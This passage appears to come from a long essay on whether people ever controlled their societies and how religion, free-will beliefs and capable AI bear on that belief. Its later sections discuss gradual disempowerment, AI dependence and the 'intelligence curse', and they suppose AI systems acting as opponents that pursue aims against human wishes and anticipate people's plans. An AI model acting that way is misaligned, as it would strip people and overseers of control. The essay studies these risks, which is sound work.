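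Historians soon objected that bankers in Florence and cloth merchants in Flanders were capitalists long before Calvin was born. In 2009, Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann found that Protestant counties in nineteenth-century Prussia were richer than Catholic ones, but that their higher literacy could account for most of the gap. Martin Luther had wanted everyone to read the Bible, and being able to read was also useful in business. Davide Cantoni compared 272 cities in the German lands between 1300 and 1900 and found that Protestant cities grew no faster than Catholic ones. However, most German Protestants were Lutherans, so neither study directly tests how belief in predestination affected Calvinists.

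Weber's economic argument has therefore not held up well, but a narrower part of it survives. People can believe that God has settled everything and still act with great energy, including in politics. Calvin told private citizens to obey even wicked kings, but said that lesser magistrates had a duty to restrain such kings. In 1649 English Puritans, many of them convinced that providence directed their every victory, tried and beheaded their king. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued in 1965 that such "saints" were the first modern revolutionaries, because their faith had taught them discipline and organisation.

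### How belief in a higher power kept the peace

Religion contributed to order most obviously by giving rulers a right to rule. *State Support for Religion and Government Legitimacy in Christian-Majority Countries* (Fox and Breslawski, 2023) calls this a "descending" theory of legitimacy, in which authority comes down from God to the king, rather than an "ascending" one, in which it comes up from the people. Subjects who accepted the descending theory did not need to believe they had any say, or even to think well of the king, since Augustine had taught that God also appoints bad rulers.

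Religion also explained suffering that nobody could have prevented. Survivors of a plague could see it as a punishment or a test from God rather than bad luck, which gave them something to learn from it and a way to respond. Karma explained a low birth in a similar way. According to one passage in the Chandogya Upanishad, an early Hindu scripture, people of good conduct will have a good birth, for example as a priest, while others may return as a dog or an outcast. This made the hierarchy look deserved, which benefited those at the top.

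People still turn to God after disasters they could not have foreseen. In *Acts of God?*, Bentzen (2018) combined surveys of religious belief with maps of earthquakes. She compared districts within the same country so that differences between countries would not distort the result. People who lived 1,000 kilometres closer to a high-risk earthquake zone scored about 6 percentage points higher on a combined measure of religious belief. The result was roughly the same when she left out the danger zones themselves, where earthquakes might have made people poorer. The risk of tropical storms had no such effect, perhaps because forecasters can predict them.

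Places near fault lines may differ in other ways, so Bentzen also followed about 250 districts over time. After an earthquake, the importance people attached to God rose by 7.6 percentage points compared with districts that had none. The effect wore off after about a decade. Future earthquakes made no difference to present belief, as expected if earthquakes caused the rise. Churchgoing did not change, which suggests that people wanted comfort more than material help from the church. But only 39 of the 366 comparisons in her simplest test involved an earthquake, and she found no clear effect on answers to three other questions, including whether people believed in God.

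An earthquake causes a real loss of control, unlike the writing exercises in the experiments on compensatory control, but Bentzen's result still concerns belief rather than obedience. She cites a study by Marianna Belloc and colleagues that relates more directly to politics. They found that earthquakes delayed the change to self-government in medieval Italian cities, but only where one person held both religious and political power. Frightened citizens apparently became more willing to tolerate such a ruler.

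Finally, rituals gave people something to do. Bentzen describes research on Israeli women during the 2006 Lebanon war, which found that reciting psalms reduced anxiety among those facing the uncontrollable conditions of war but did not help with everyday problems. The Chinese philosopher Xunzi had noticed in the third century BCE that rituals could be useful even if they did not influence events. He wrote that rain after a prayer means no more than rain without one, but he still wanted officials to perform the ceremony. He thought educated people would see it as an ornament to government, while everyone else would believe it involved the spirits.

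### When the same beliefs brought rulers down

A king who takes credit for good harvests is likely to be blamed for bad ones. Under China's Mandate of Heaven, floods, droughts and even eclipses could be taken as warnings that the dynasty had lost its right to rule, and rebels used them to justify revolt. Emperors sometimes responded to disasters with edicts in which they confessed their faults, granted amnesties or cut taxes.

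It is hard to tell how many rebels cared about omens and how many were just hungry. The economist Ruixue Jia studied 267 Chinese prefectures over four centuries and found that an exceptional drought raised the chance of a peasant revolt in a given year by about 0.7 percentage points, more than doubling it. After farmers began to grow sweet potatoes, which tolerate drought, the increase was only about 0.2 points. The new crop reduced hunger but did not prevent drought, so people probably didn't rebel mainly because they saw drought as a sign of Heaven's anger. But they might have seen famine as the sign.

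Egypt raises the same difficulty. Future Earth's *Volcanic eruptions linked to social unrest in Ancient Egypt* reports that a team including Francis Ludlow and Joseph Manning found that large eruptions tended to precede weak Nile floods. Eruptions also preceded several political upheavals under the Greek dynasty that ruled Egypt from the late fourth century BCE, including a twenty-year revolt at Thebes. *Floods, droughts, and environmental circumscription in early state development* (Mayoral and Olsson, 2024) explains the stability of earlier Egypt without mentioning the gods. It argues that the state was most stable when the land along the Nile was far more productive than the surrounding land, because peasants then had nowhere better to go.

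In medieval Egypt, the harvest depended on the summer flood, and too little or too much water could ruin it. In *Revolt on the Nile*, Chaney (2013) used centuries of flood records and found that when the flood was unusually high or low, the country's highest-ranking religious authority, a judge, was less likely to lose his post. Religious buildings also received more resources relative to secular ones.

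Chaney argues that hungry people were ready to revolt and that the judge could bring them out together. In Granovetter's terms, someone with a high threshold, who would join only a large crowd, can join at once if a cleric everyone trusts has told the whole city to assemble. So the sultan had good reason to keep the judge happy until the next harvest. The flood records don't show this bargaining, and the sultan might also have deferred to the judge because fear made him more pious, though Chaney thinks the evidence favours his own interpretation. If he is right, the judge's power to keep a hungry city quiet depended on his ability to start a revolt.

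Some of the most violent religious revolts came from people who expected God to replace the existing order. In February 1534, radical Protestants known as Anabaptists won control of the town council in Münster, in north-western Germany. Jan Matthys, a baker from Haarlem, announced that the world would end at Easter and that only Münster would be safe. The new rulers drove out people who refused adult baptism and seized private wealth for common use. At Easter, Matthys rode out with a few followers against the bishop's besieging army and was killed. His successor, a young tailor named Jan van Leiden, introduced polygamy, had himself crowned king and executed opponents while the city starved. The bishop's troops broke in sixteen months after the Anabaptists took power.

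The Taiping rebellion in China was far larger. Hong Xiuquan, a village teacher who had repeatedly failed the civil service examinations, concluded from a series of visions that he was the younger brother of Jesus Christ. His followers rose against the Qing dynasty in the early 1850s, captured Nanjing in 1853 and held it for eleven years. By common estimates, 20 million or more people died. Poverty, ethnic feuds and the dynasty's defeat by Britain all helped Hong to recruit, so his theology alone can't explain the war.

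These rebels did not doubt that they would win. A prophet can give people the hope they need to protest, even if they have no army and little money. Someone who is certain that God will strike down the enemy may need very few companions before he joins a revolt. Belief that God is in control can therefore keep a peasant at home or lead him to rebel, depending on whose side he thinks God has taken.

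### Governments that support religion today

If God's approval once made rulers legitimate, modern governments might hope to gain legitimacy by supporting a church. Fox and Breslawski tested this in 54 mostly Christian countries, using World Values Survey answers from 1990 to 2014. They counted how many of 52 kinds of support each government gave to religion, such as paying for religious schools or punishing blasphemy. The average was about eight. They compared this count with people's confidence in their government and parliament, after allowing for national wealth, inequality, level of democracy and how religious each person was.

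An increase from 4 kinds of state support for religion to 11 was associated with an 11% fall in confidence in the government and a 29% fall in confidence in parliament. Funding for religion and close ties between church and state accounted for most of this negative relationship, while restrictions on abortion and homosexuality were associated with higher confidence.

The negative relationship was about as strong among devout people as among everyone else, though the devout might be expected to welcome a government that helps their church. Fox and Breslawski suggest that many believers think their religion is purer when officials keep out of it. They point to Poland, where internet searches about how to leave the Catholic Church reached a fifteen-year high in 2020 after a ruling that tightened the abortion law. That case also shows that a policy popular with some believers can drive others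 away.

The study can't establish that supporting religion causes distrust, because a government that people already distrust has more reason to seek the clergy's help. The pattern has exceptions, such as Denmark, which has an established church and some of the most trusting citizens in the world. The study is also weak evidence about medieval France, where people believed God had chosen their king. Modern support for religion, such as a grant to a church school, does not revive that belief in voters who think they chose the government.

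### What people had in place of human control

Believers in divine rule mostly thought that events had a purpose and that their own behavior made some difference. They also dealt with people who claimed to speak for the higher power or to be heard by it. A Chinese farmer could not argue with Heaven, but he could complain to the magistrate who performed its ceremonies, and a medieval Egyptian could take his grievance to a judge. During droughts, Chinese villagers even put the statue of a rain god out in the sun so that the god would feel the heat.

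These intermediaries were as important as the doctrine. They explained disasters in terms people understood, and since they were human, people could bribe, shame or replace them. Where people trusted neither the order nor the men who spoke for it, as in Münster in 1534, belief in God did not protect the authorities.

Large societies have lasted for centuries without most people believing that humans were in control, so a society doesn't need that belief to hold together. A broader belief, that somebody trustworthy is in charge and can be reached, may have helped. Even this is uncertain, because lords had soldiers, most peasants had nowhere else to go, and historians have no medieval Europe without the Church to compare.

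Losing a belief is also different from never having held it. A thirteenth-century villager did not feel he had lost anything when the priest told him that God decided the harvest, because he had never supposed that anyone else did. People who grew up expecting to choose their governments might be much less calm about learning that a higher power was in control, and the history of religious societies offers little guidance on how they would react.

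## Were humans ever in control, and does it matter if the belief is false?

People can doubt that humans control their societies even if they don't believe in God or fate. Since the eighteenth century, several secular writers have argued that nobody is in charge, and that history results from millions of people pursuing their own aims and getting in one another's way. If they are right, belief in human control was false long before computers existed, and one might conclude that there is no human control for AI to take away.

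### Order that nobody planned

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson, in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), wrote that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". People try to fix immediate problems or gain immediate advantages, and the combined effects are something none of them imagined. Ferguson therefore distrusted stories in which a single founder, such as Lycurgus of Sparta, invents a whole constitution. The English language is a familiar example of an institution that formed this way, since people created all its words but nobody designed the language as a whole.

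The economist Friedrich Hayek took up Ferguson's remark and called this kind of result "spontaneous order". In a 1945 article he used the price of tin to explain it. Suppose tin becomes scarce because someone has found a new use for it or a mine has closed. The price rises, and a canner in another country uses less. He does not need to know why tin is scarce, and nobody has to tell him to cut back. Hayek thought no planning office could do as well, because it could never collect all the facts scattered among buyers and sellers.

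Karl Marx had a different view of markets, but he too doubted that people choose the society they live in. "Men make their own history, but they do not make it as they please," he wrote in 1852, because they have to start from circumstances left by the past. A weaver in 1840 could not choose whether there should be mills, even if he could choose which one to work in. Marx's collaborator Friedrich Engels added in a letter of 1890 that each person's will conflicts with everyone else's, so the outcome is something that no one willed. Both men expected this to change, because they thought workers could one day bring the economy under conscious joint control. They therefore support the claim that humans have not been in control but reject the claim that humans never could be.

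### Napoleon's orders and Ellul's machines

In the second epilogue to *War and Peace* (1869), Leo Tolstoy disputed historians' claim that Napoleon's army invaded Russia because Napoleon ordered it to. He pointed out that Napoleon had also spent years ordering an invasion of England that never took place. He argued that people remember the orders that happened to fit what the army later did and forget the rest. He compared a leader to the wave in front of a moving ship. The wave is ahead of the ship whichever way it turns, so a passenger might think the wave is leading.

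Tolstoy's examples prove less than he wanted. Napoleon's orders to invade England, which were never carried out, show that a commander needs the means and other people's cooperation, but they do not show that the same people would have acted without him. It is hard to believe that hundreds of thousands of men would have marched on Moscow in 1812 if Napoleon had died in 1811.

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made a similar case about technology in *The Technological Society* (1954). He argued that once one method is measurably more efficient than another, nobody really chooses between them, because a firm or army that rejects the better method will lose to one that adopts it. Each new method also causes problems that require further methods, as cars led to traffic lights and then to traffic engineers.

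In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner took seriously the idea that humans do not control technology. He thought this happens because people sleepwalk, not because machines have a life of their own. People adopt a device for one purpose, rearrange their lives to suit it, and end up adjusting their goals to whatever the device does well. A town that widens its roads for cars may find twenty years later that nobody can reach the shops on foot, although no one voted for that.

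Ellul's version is too strong, because people sometimes refuse a technology that works. In 1978, Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% not to switch on a nuclear power station they had already built. Winner's version is harder to dismiss, because he accepts that such refusals happen and claims only that they are rare.

### Can people lose control they never had?

An argument about AI follows from this. Nobody has ever steered history, so AI systems, however capable, cannot take control of it away from people. This is a comforting thought, because humans have mostly coped with markets, wars and inventions that no one controlled.

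This argument uses "control" in two senses. Hayek and Tolstoy show at most that no person or group has ever had complete control of events. People fear losing partial control to AI, such as the ability to vote out a government or close a dangerous factory. Chin and colleagues stress that control comes in degrees. People who never had complete control can therefore still lose the partial control they have, and they would notice the loss.

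Nobody controlled the course of history in central Mexico in 1519 either. The people of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, had to live with droughts and hostile neighbours, but they still lost a great deal of control when the Spanish and their local allies took the city in 1521.

Hayek still saw a role for deliberate reform. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he compared a wise reformer to a gardener, who cannot build a plant but can give it the conditions it needs. Choosing the rules under which a market grows is a real form of control, even if nobody can predict next year's price of tin.

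### Changing course on purpose

Chin and colleagues cite the ozone treaty as an example of humanity steering itself. People agreed on a distant goal, paid to reach it and then corrected their mistakes, which one would not expect if people only ever drifted.

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, and in 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss over Antarctica. In September 1987, two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They soon decided this was too weak. In 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs completely and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since ratified the treaty. Scientists at NASA and elsewhere estimated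 in 2009 that without the treaty, about two-thirds of the world's ozone would have been destroyed by 2065.

The prospect of regulation seems to have pushed DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, to look for substitutes. It largely stopped looking in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed when regulation looked likely again. This suggests that the diplomats did more than appear to lead a change industry was about to make anyway, as a follower of Tolstoy might claim. The parties could also detect and correct failures. In 2018 researchers reported that someone was still releasing CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals. Other researchers traced much of the increase in emissions to eastern China, the Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again.

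One clear counterexample, such as the control of CFCs, is enough to refute the claim that humans were "never in control". But CFCs were a favourable case. Governments also signed a climate treaty in 1992, yet yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since then.

### A process and an opponent

The "never in control" argument also assumes that AI would be one more impersonal force, like a market. *G-d as Capitalist Evolution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers the idea that capitalism will push ordinary humans aside as a matter of course, but objects that this personifies capitalism, when neither capitalism nor evolution wants anything.

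A highly capable AI system might pursue a goal and change its plans when people got in the way. It might also prepare for their plans in advance, as a strong chess player does. People have learned to live with rivers and other impersonal forces largely by trial and error, which works much less well against an opponent who is also learning. If *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* is right that human efforts are so far the only goal-directed influence on the future, then nothing else has yet deliberately worked against us, even if people have never controlled the future themselves.

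The contrast is imperfect. Markets contain many people who fight back, as tobacco companies did for decades by casting doubt on the evidence that smoking causes cancer. And thousands of AI systems working for rival firms, with no lasting aims of their own, could resemble a market more than a chess player. This reply therefore depends on the assumption that AI systems would have aims and pursue them against human wishes.

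Ferguson's phrase suggests a worry that does not depend on this assumption. The unplanned social arrangements he described were still the result of *human* action, so people could end many of them by refusing to take part. A custom dies when people stop following it, and a shop closes when they stop buying from it. If machines did most of the work and trading, an arrangement might continue after people had withdrawn from it.

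### Could people need a false belief?

Even if humans never had any control, AI could still do harm by revealing this, because people can lose a belief whether or not it is true. A child who learns that Father Christmas doesn't exist still loses something.

The Israeli philosopher Saul Smilansky has defended a false belief of this kind in the debate on free will. In *Free Will and Illusion* (2000) he argues that people do not have free will in the deepest sense, since nobody is ultimately the source of their own character. He still sees a real difference between a thief and a man forced to steal at gunpoint, and thinks society should respect it. But he fears what would happen if everyone fully grasped that even the thief could not have made himself a better man. Wrongdoers might feel no real remorse, since they could say that they had no choice. People might also take less pride in their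 achievements and care less about never punishing the innocent.

Smilansky thinks most people already believe in the deeper kind of free will, that this illusion is mostly beneficial, and that destroying it would be risky. He does not propose tricking the public. Almond and Verba made a similar claim about politics, describing citizens' confidence in their own influence as partly a useful myth. Whether a government would be entitled to keep such a myth going is a separate question.

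Other philosophers, including Derk Pereboom and Gregg Caruso, expect nearly the opposite. They think that people who stopped believing in free will would become less vengeful and no longer assume that the poor deserve to be poor. Psychologists have tried to find out who is right.

### Reading about free will and then cheating

The best-known experiments are in *The Value of Believing in Free Will* (Vohs and Schooler, 2008). In one, 15 undergraduates read a passage by Francis Crick arguing that free will is an illusion, and another 15 read a passage by Crick on consciousness that did not mention free will. They all then did 20 sums on a computer. The experimenter told them that, because of a fault, the answer to each sum would appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to work honestly. Those who had read that free will is an illusion let the answer appear 14.0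 times on average, compared with 9.7 times for the others.

Doing nothing counted as cheating in this test, so the passage might have made students passive rather than dishonest. In a second experiment, with 122 students, some groups marked their own answers to 15 problems, shredded the sheets and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. Students who had spent 15 minutes reading statements against free will took more money than those in any other condition. The researchers knew only how much each small group had taken, so one or two people in a group might have done all the cheating.

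Other psychologists struggled to get the same results. Rolf Zwaan repeated the arithmetic experiment online in 2013 with 152 people and found no effect on cheating or even on belief in free will. He had also learned that the original students came from the University of Utah and that about half were active in the Mormon Church, where free will is an important doctrine. The published article did not mention this. In a second attempt with 60 people in a laboratory, readers of the passage against free will cheated 3.8 times on average and the others 2.9 times, a difference that chance could easily explain. Zwaan also wrote that the money experiment contained a statistical error and that its true effect was much smaller than reported.

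In *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?* (2020), Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues ran five studies with about 2,500 people in total and called their efforts "largely unsuccessful". Even changing people's beliefs was harder than earlier work had suggested. *Many Labs 5*, a replication by a large group of researchers, tested whether earlier attempts had failed because Crick's prose was hard to follow and the questionnaire was unreliable. Improving both did not restore the effect.

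The fullest review is *Manipulating Belief in Free Will and Its Downstream Consequences*, by Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022). Schooler was a co-author. The review covers 145 experiments, including 95 unpublished ones, which matters because journals prefer striking results. Messages against free will weakened belief in it by 0.29 standard deviations. About 61% of people who had not seen such a message believed in free will more strongly than the average person who had. The effect was smaller at the end of the session, so it probably faded within the hour.

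It is unclear whether the messages also made people behave worse. Antisocial behaviour rose by 0.33 standard deviations, but this effect came mostly from small studies and fell to zero after correction for that. Cheating alone rose by 0.39 across eight experiments, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. It also fell to zero after correction, though Genschow and colleagues warn that the correction is unreliable with so few studies. Their wider test of all the reported consequences gave no clear evidence either way.

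Perhaps the messages were too weak, and someone who had rejected free will for years would behave differently. Damien Crone and Neil Levy studied the beliefs people already had. According to Pacific Standard's *You Can Deny Free Will Exists and Not Be a Jerk*, believers in free will were no less likely to cheat in a dice game and, if anything, slightly less generous. In *Not the free will worth looking for*, Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) suggest this is because people don't consult a general theory of free will when they judge a wrongdoer. A shopkeeper who catches a boy stealing wants to know whether the boy meant to do it and could have stopped himself, and a passage by Francis Crick doesn't answer either question.

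### What people in 46 countries think of tax cheats

Experiments on students provide little evidence about whole societies, so a large survey helps. Martin, Rigoni and Vohs (2017), in *Free will beliefs predict attitudes toward unethical behavior and criminal punishment*, analysed answers from 65,111 people in 46 countries in the 2005–2009 wave of the World Values Survey. They averaged each person's answers to the questions about free choice and fate, then compared this score with how wrong the person thought it was to cheat on taxes, claim benefits falsely, dodge fares and take bribes. States cannot police these ordinary offences closely, so attitudes to them bear directly on social stability.

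People who believed more strongly in free will were slightly less tolerant of such offences. A person at the top of the ten-point belief scale would be about 0.2 points stricter, on another ten-point scale, than a similar person at the bottom. The gap was about 0.45 points in countries with clean and accountable governments, such as Japan and Chile, but there was no clear link in countries with corrupt governments. The quality of the government mattered more than belief. A one-point improvement on the researchers' ten-point index of institutional integrity went with five times as much extra strictness as a one-point increase in belief.

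The survey cannot show that the belief causes the attitude, and Martin and colleagues accept that the attitude might cause the belief. When they tested the two questions separately, belief in free choice predicted intolerance of these offences, but belief about fate did not. This weakens the result as evidence about belief in human control, because the fate question is closer to that belief than the free choice question is.

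The link with punishment was stronger. Support for punishing criminals severely rose by about 0.6 points from the bottom of the belief scale to the top. Walton, Kirkland and Bastian (2026), in *Free will belief predicts everyday punitiveness across 44 countries*, found the same tendency for minor wrongs among 8,917 people. Believers in free will thought that someone who kept excess change, or dented a parked car and drove off, deserved more punishment. The effect was again small, and weaker than that of religion. But it suggests that the belief has drawbacks, since a society that is quick to punish may also be less forgiving. Belief in human control could have a similar drawback because, as Hirschman noticed, people who think that somebody decides who gets ahead also have somebody to blame.

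### Free will is a poor stand-in for collective control

Smilansky's fear has little experimental support so far. This is mildly reassuring about AI because it suggests that people do not start to cheat whenever an argument shakes one of their deeper beliefs, though it does not support much more than that.

Belief in free will is about individual choices, so a person can hold it without believing in human control, or the reverse. When depositors rush to withdraw their savings from a shaky bank, each chooses freely, but together they cause a collapse that none of them wanted. Conversely, the American psychologist B. F. Skinner denied that people have free will but was confident that they could redesign their whole culture, and he wrote a novel about a community that had done so.

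The experiments also measured acts like a student taking three extra dollars, which is not the same as giving up voting or joining a riot. And reading a message whose effect wears off within the hour is very different from spending ten years in a country where machines make more and more of the decisions.

Belief in collective control also differs from belief in free will because it can help make itself true. Believing in free will cannot create it if it does not exist. But delegates who think they can ban a chemical will turn up and negotiate, which makes a ban possible. If they think they cannot, they will stay at home and there will be no ban. The belief may therefore be false in a society that has given up and roughly true in one that has not, and people would then have a reason to keep it other than protecting an illusion. They would still need the means to act, since a town cannot prevent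 earthquakes by believing that it can.

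## How could a far more capable AI weaken belief in human control?

People can believe in human control partly because they can point to things humans have changed on purpose, such as the cut in CFC use. An AI system far better than any person at nearly all mental work could weaken that belief by taking over so many decisions that humans lost control and noticed, or by only making them think they had lost it. Most writers on the subject worry about the loss of actual control, so their arguments apply to belief only if people would notice that loss.

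### When the machine's judgement is better

A health minister who decides which hospitals to expand might be right 80% of the time, and an AI system 95% of the time. If each decision is a yes or no and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 23 decisions in every 100, and the system will be right in 19 of those and the minister in four. A minister who knows this should usually defer to the system. If she overrules it and is wrong, she will have trouble explaining herself to parliament. After some years she may sign whatever it recommends, and her officials, who no longer work through the decisions themselves, will be bad at spotting the four cases in which she would have been right.

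Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect something like this in government. Politicians might still formally make decisions but ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a commercial version. Before people compete with AI agents, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams win because they are faster, even though their work reflects human values less well, important work will drift away from what people want.

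However, people can defer to a better judge without losing control, as *Who's in Charge?* also accepts. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people delegate all the time and keep the power to change the goals, the rules or the person in charge. An airline passenger, for example, chooses where to go but doesn't fly the plane. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply to Kulveit and colleagues, goes further, arguing that humans are often selfish and incompetent, so handing decisions to an "aligned" AI, one that reliably pursues what people want, could give them more effective control. A minister who used such an AI to shorten waiting lists would have set a goal and achieved it, which is roughly what Chin and colleagues mean by control.

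Deference to AI would therefore weaken belief in human control only if people could no longer take decisions back, or thought they couldn't. Until then, voters may well credit ministers for an AI's work, as they now do for the work of civil servants they have never heard of.

### Governments that cannot do without the system

A government might choose to use an AI system and later find that it has no alternative, because its experienced staff have retired, nobody has trained replacements, and switching the system off would stop pension payments within days. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that human decisions might even come to look like an inefficiency or a security risk.

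A government's power over an AI system depends on whether it can check the system's answers and whether it can replace the system. A ministry that can't check the answers but can hire another supplier has some power, like a patient who knows no medicine but can see a second doctor. If it can do neither, it has formal authority but no real power.

Governments already depend on computer systems that they struggle to understand or replace. In April 2020 the governor of New Jersey asked for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959, because the state's old unemployment system could not handle a surge in claims. People did not conclude from this that machines governed the state. But the system only carried out rules that people had written, and specialists could still read its code.

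*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, responds to worries about disempowerment by arguing that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. They probably will keep these powers in law, but a party elected on a promise to change the pension rules would still need the government's existing system to make the change. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. That might help, though citizens who can't check the government's system may be no better able to check their own.

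Voters would probably notice this kind of dependence when they voted for a change and didn't get it. Greeks had a similar experience in July 2015, when 61% of voters rejected their creditors' terms in a referendum and the government accepted terms at least as harsh eight days later. Turnout fell from 64% in that January's election to 57% in September's. But the September election was the third national vote that year, so some people may just have been tired of voting.

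### When the state no longer needs its people

Governments educate their citizens and listen to them partly because they need them. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. If AI did nearly all the work, the first reason would disappear.

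People would lose much of their bargaining power if AI replaced them as workers and soldiers. Suppose workers pay 60% of a government's yearly tax revenue. A month-long general strike would cost it 5% of that revenue. If AI companies came to pay most of the tax and workers only 10%, the same strike would cost less than 1%, and the factories would keep running. Refusing to fight would also achieve little if machines did the fighting. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 in 1918, two years after it began conscripting them. A government with robot soldiers would not owe people anything for fighting. It also would not have to worry about its guards' opinions, as Hume's tyrant did.

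Drago and Laine compare such a government with a rentier state, which lives mainly on oil or another natural resource instead of taxing what its people produce. The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. War explains much of that poverty, but Drago and Laine argue that rulers who can sell minerals gain little from building schools. They expect AI to be worse than oil, because an oil state still needs some people to run its wells, army and offices, and has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. They also fear that nobody could rise through talent any more, in which case Hirschman's driver would have no reason to think his lane would ever move.

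Drago and Laine discuss exceptions to this comparison. Oman and Equatorial Guinea earned similar amounts per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think that threats of revolt made Gulf rulers, especially Oman's, spend more on their people. Acemoglu and Robinson make a similar argument about nineteenth-century Europe. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which proposes that governments tax AI use before they lose the incentive to care about their citizens, lists Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty. That is hard to reconcile with Oman's record on child mortality.

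Norway escaped the curse too, because it was already a well-run democracy when it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth over $300,000 per person. Most published studies find that oil generally harms democracy, but some credible ones find no effect, or find one only in certain places or periods.

Drago and Laine reply that cheap drones and better surveillance would make revolt much less frightening to a ruler than it was in Oman, and that a ruler who has bought off the public can always go back to repression. They conclude that a country probably has to be democratic before such AI arrives. This seems right, but it means the effect of capable AI would vary with a country's institutions.

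People would lose belief in human control by this route if they tried their old methods and saw them fail, for example by going on a strike that nobody noticed. Citizens of a generous state might never try those methods. A Norwegian living on income from an AI fund could still believe that she and her neighbours ran the country, and she would be right as long as they could vote to change the fund's rules.

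### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the economy and culture as well as the state. They argue that people could lose their influence without any plot by machines, through many small replacements that each seem sensible to whoever makes them. Most earlier warnings about AI described machines suddenly seizing power.

*Gradual Disempowerment* starts from the claim that large social systems currently serve human needs fairly well, but not automatically. People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy, and also just by being needed, since no economy or state has ever worked without human labour and thought. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it. In a later post, *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit says it is most of the reason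 civilisation serves humans at all. If machines can supply the labour and thought more cheaply, people lose this influence, and their votes and purchases also count for less.

Most people rely on wages for their spending money. Earlier machines replaced particular skills, so workers could move to other jobs, but an AI that could do any job would leave them nowhere to move. As wages disappeared, companies would have less reason to make what workers want. Companies would also let AI make more of their decisions in order to keep up with faster rivals.

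Culture has always needed people to create it and pass it on, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to die out with them. If AI systems produced most songs, news and arguments, and served as companions to many people, harmful ideas could spread without that check.

The state needs taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so it has to keep them reasonably content. If it could tax AI profits instead of wages and use AI for policing and paperwork, it would have less reason to do so.

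Losing influence in one area would make it harder for people to keep it in others. Companies that had grown rich from AI could lobby for favourable laws and pay for messages that made those laws popular. A government could use AI to shape opinion, which would make it harder for people to organise. Firms and countries would find it hard to stop replacing people, because those that kept humans in the important jobs would fall behind. Kulveit and colleagues think people could permanently lose the ability to influence events or obtain resources, perhaps even those they need to survive.

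Gradual disempowerment need not make anyone feel powerless while it is happening. Medicine might improve and incomes might rise for years, and elections would still take place on time. In the early stages, people would therefore still believe in human control after they had begun to lose that control.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would, because somebody has to own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners of capital, and if they do earn wages, governments can tax them. People would also still choose what to read and watch, and would tend to copy neighbours who were flourishing rather than those AI had visibly harmed.

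The post's author also questions how the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful states could lose control if their own AI systems told them truthfully what was coming, since so few people should be able to reach an agreement. The author guesses that if engineers do manage to align AI, all humans losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

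David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told an interviewer that owning everything at the start protects people less than it seems to. English aristocrats had the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. But aristocrats and kings lost out to other humans, so these examples better illustrate power moving between people than all humans losing it.

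Even if the critics are right, belief in human control would weaken, because a few dozen owners would be in charge and everyone else would have no influence, however much they worked together. Citizens might still believe that somebody was in control, but no longer believe that people like them could replace the owners.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that Kulveit and colleagues treat society as passive. In their account, each change reinforces the next and meets little resistance. Jedlička expects people to work out what is happening and organise against it, as film and television writers did in 2023 when they went on strike partly over AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be good at organising. He also expects people whose living depends on AI to defend it, and results to differ between Europe, China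 and the United States. This is a real gap in their argument, but Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed, and Kulveit and colleagues do assume that AI would help governments contain revolts.

Jedlička also explains how people could lose their belief in human control before they lost any control, and even before anyone had built a superhuman AI. He argues that merely expecting such an AI could disrupt a society, just as a rumour can bring down a sound bank. He calls this disruption a "social singularity".

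### Decisions that nobody can explain

In *How the Enlightenment Ends* (2018), the former American secretary of state Henry Kissinger described how he became worried about AI after hearing about AlphaGo, a program that was learning to play the board game Go. It later beat the world's best players with moves that no human had thought of. Kissinger feared that AI might misunderstand its instructions, change how people think, and achieve its goals without being able to explain its conclusions. He wrote that every civilisation has had some way to explain the world, through religion, reason, history or ideology. He asked what would happen to societies that could no longer interpret the world in terms meaningful to them, and wondered if they might share the fate of the Incas when the Spanish arrived.

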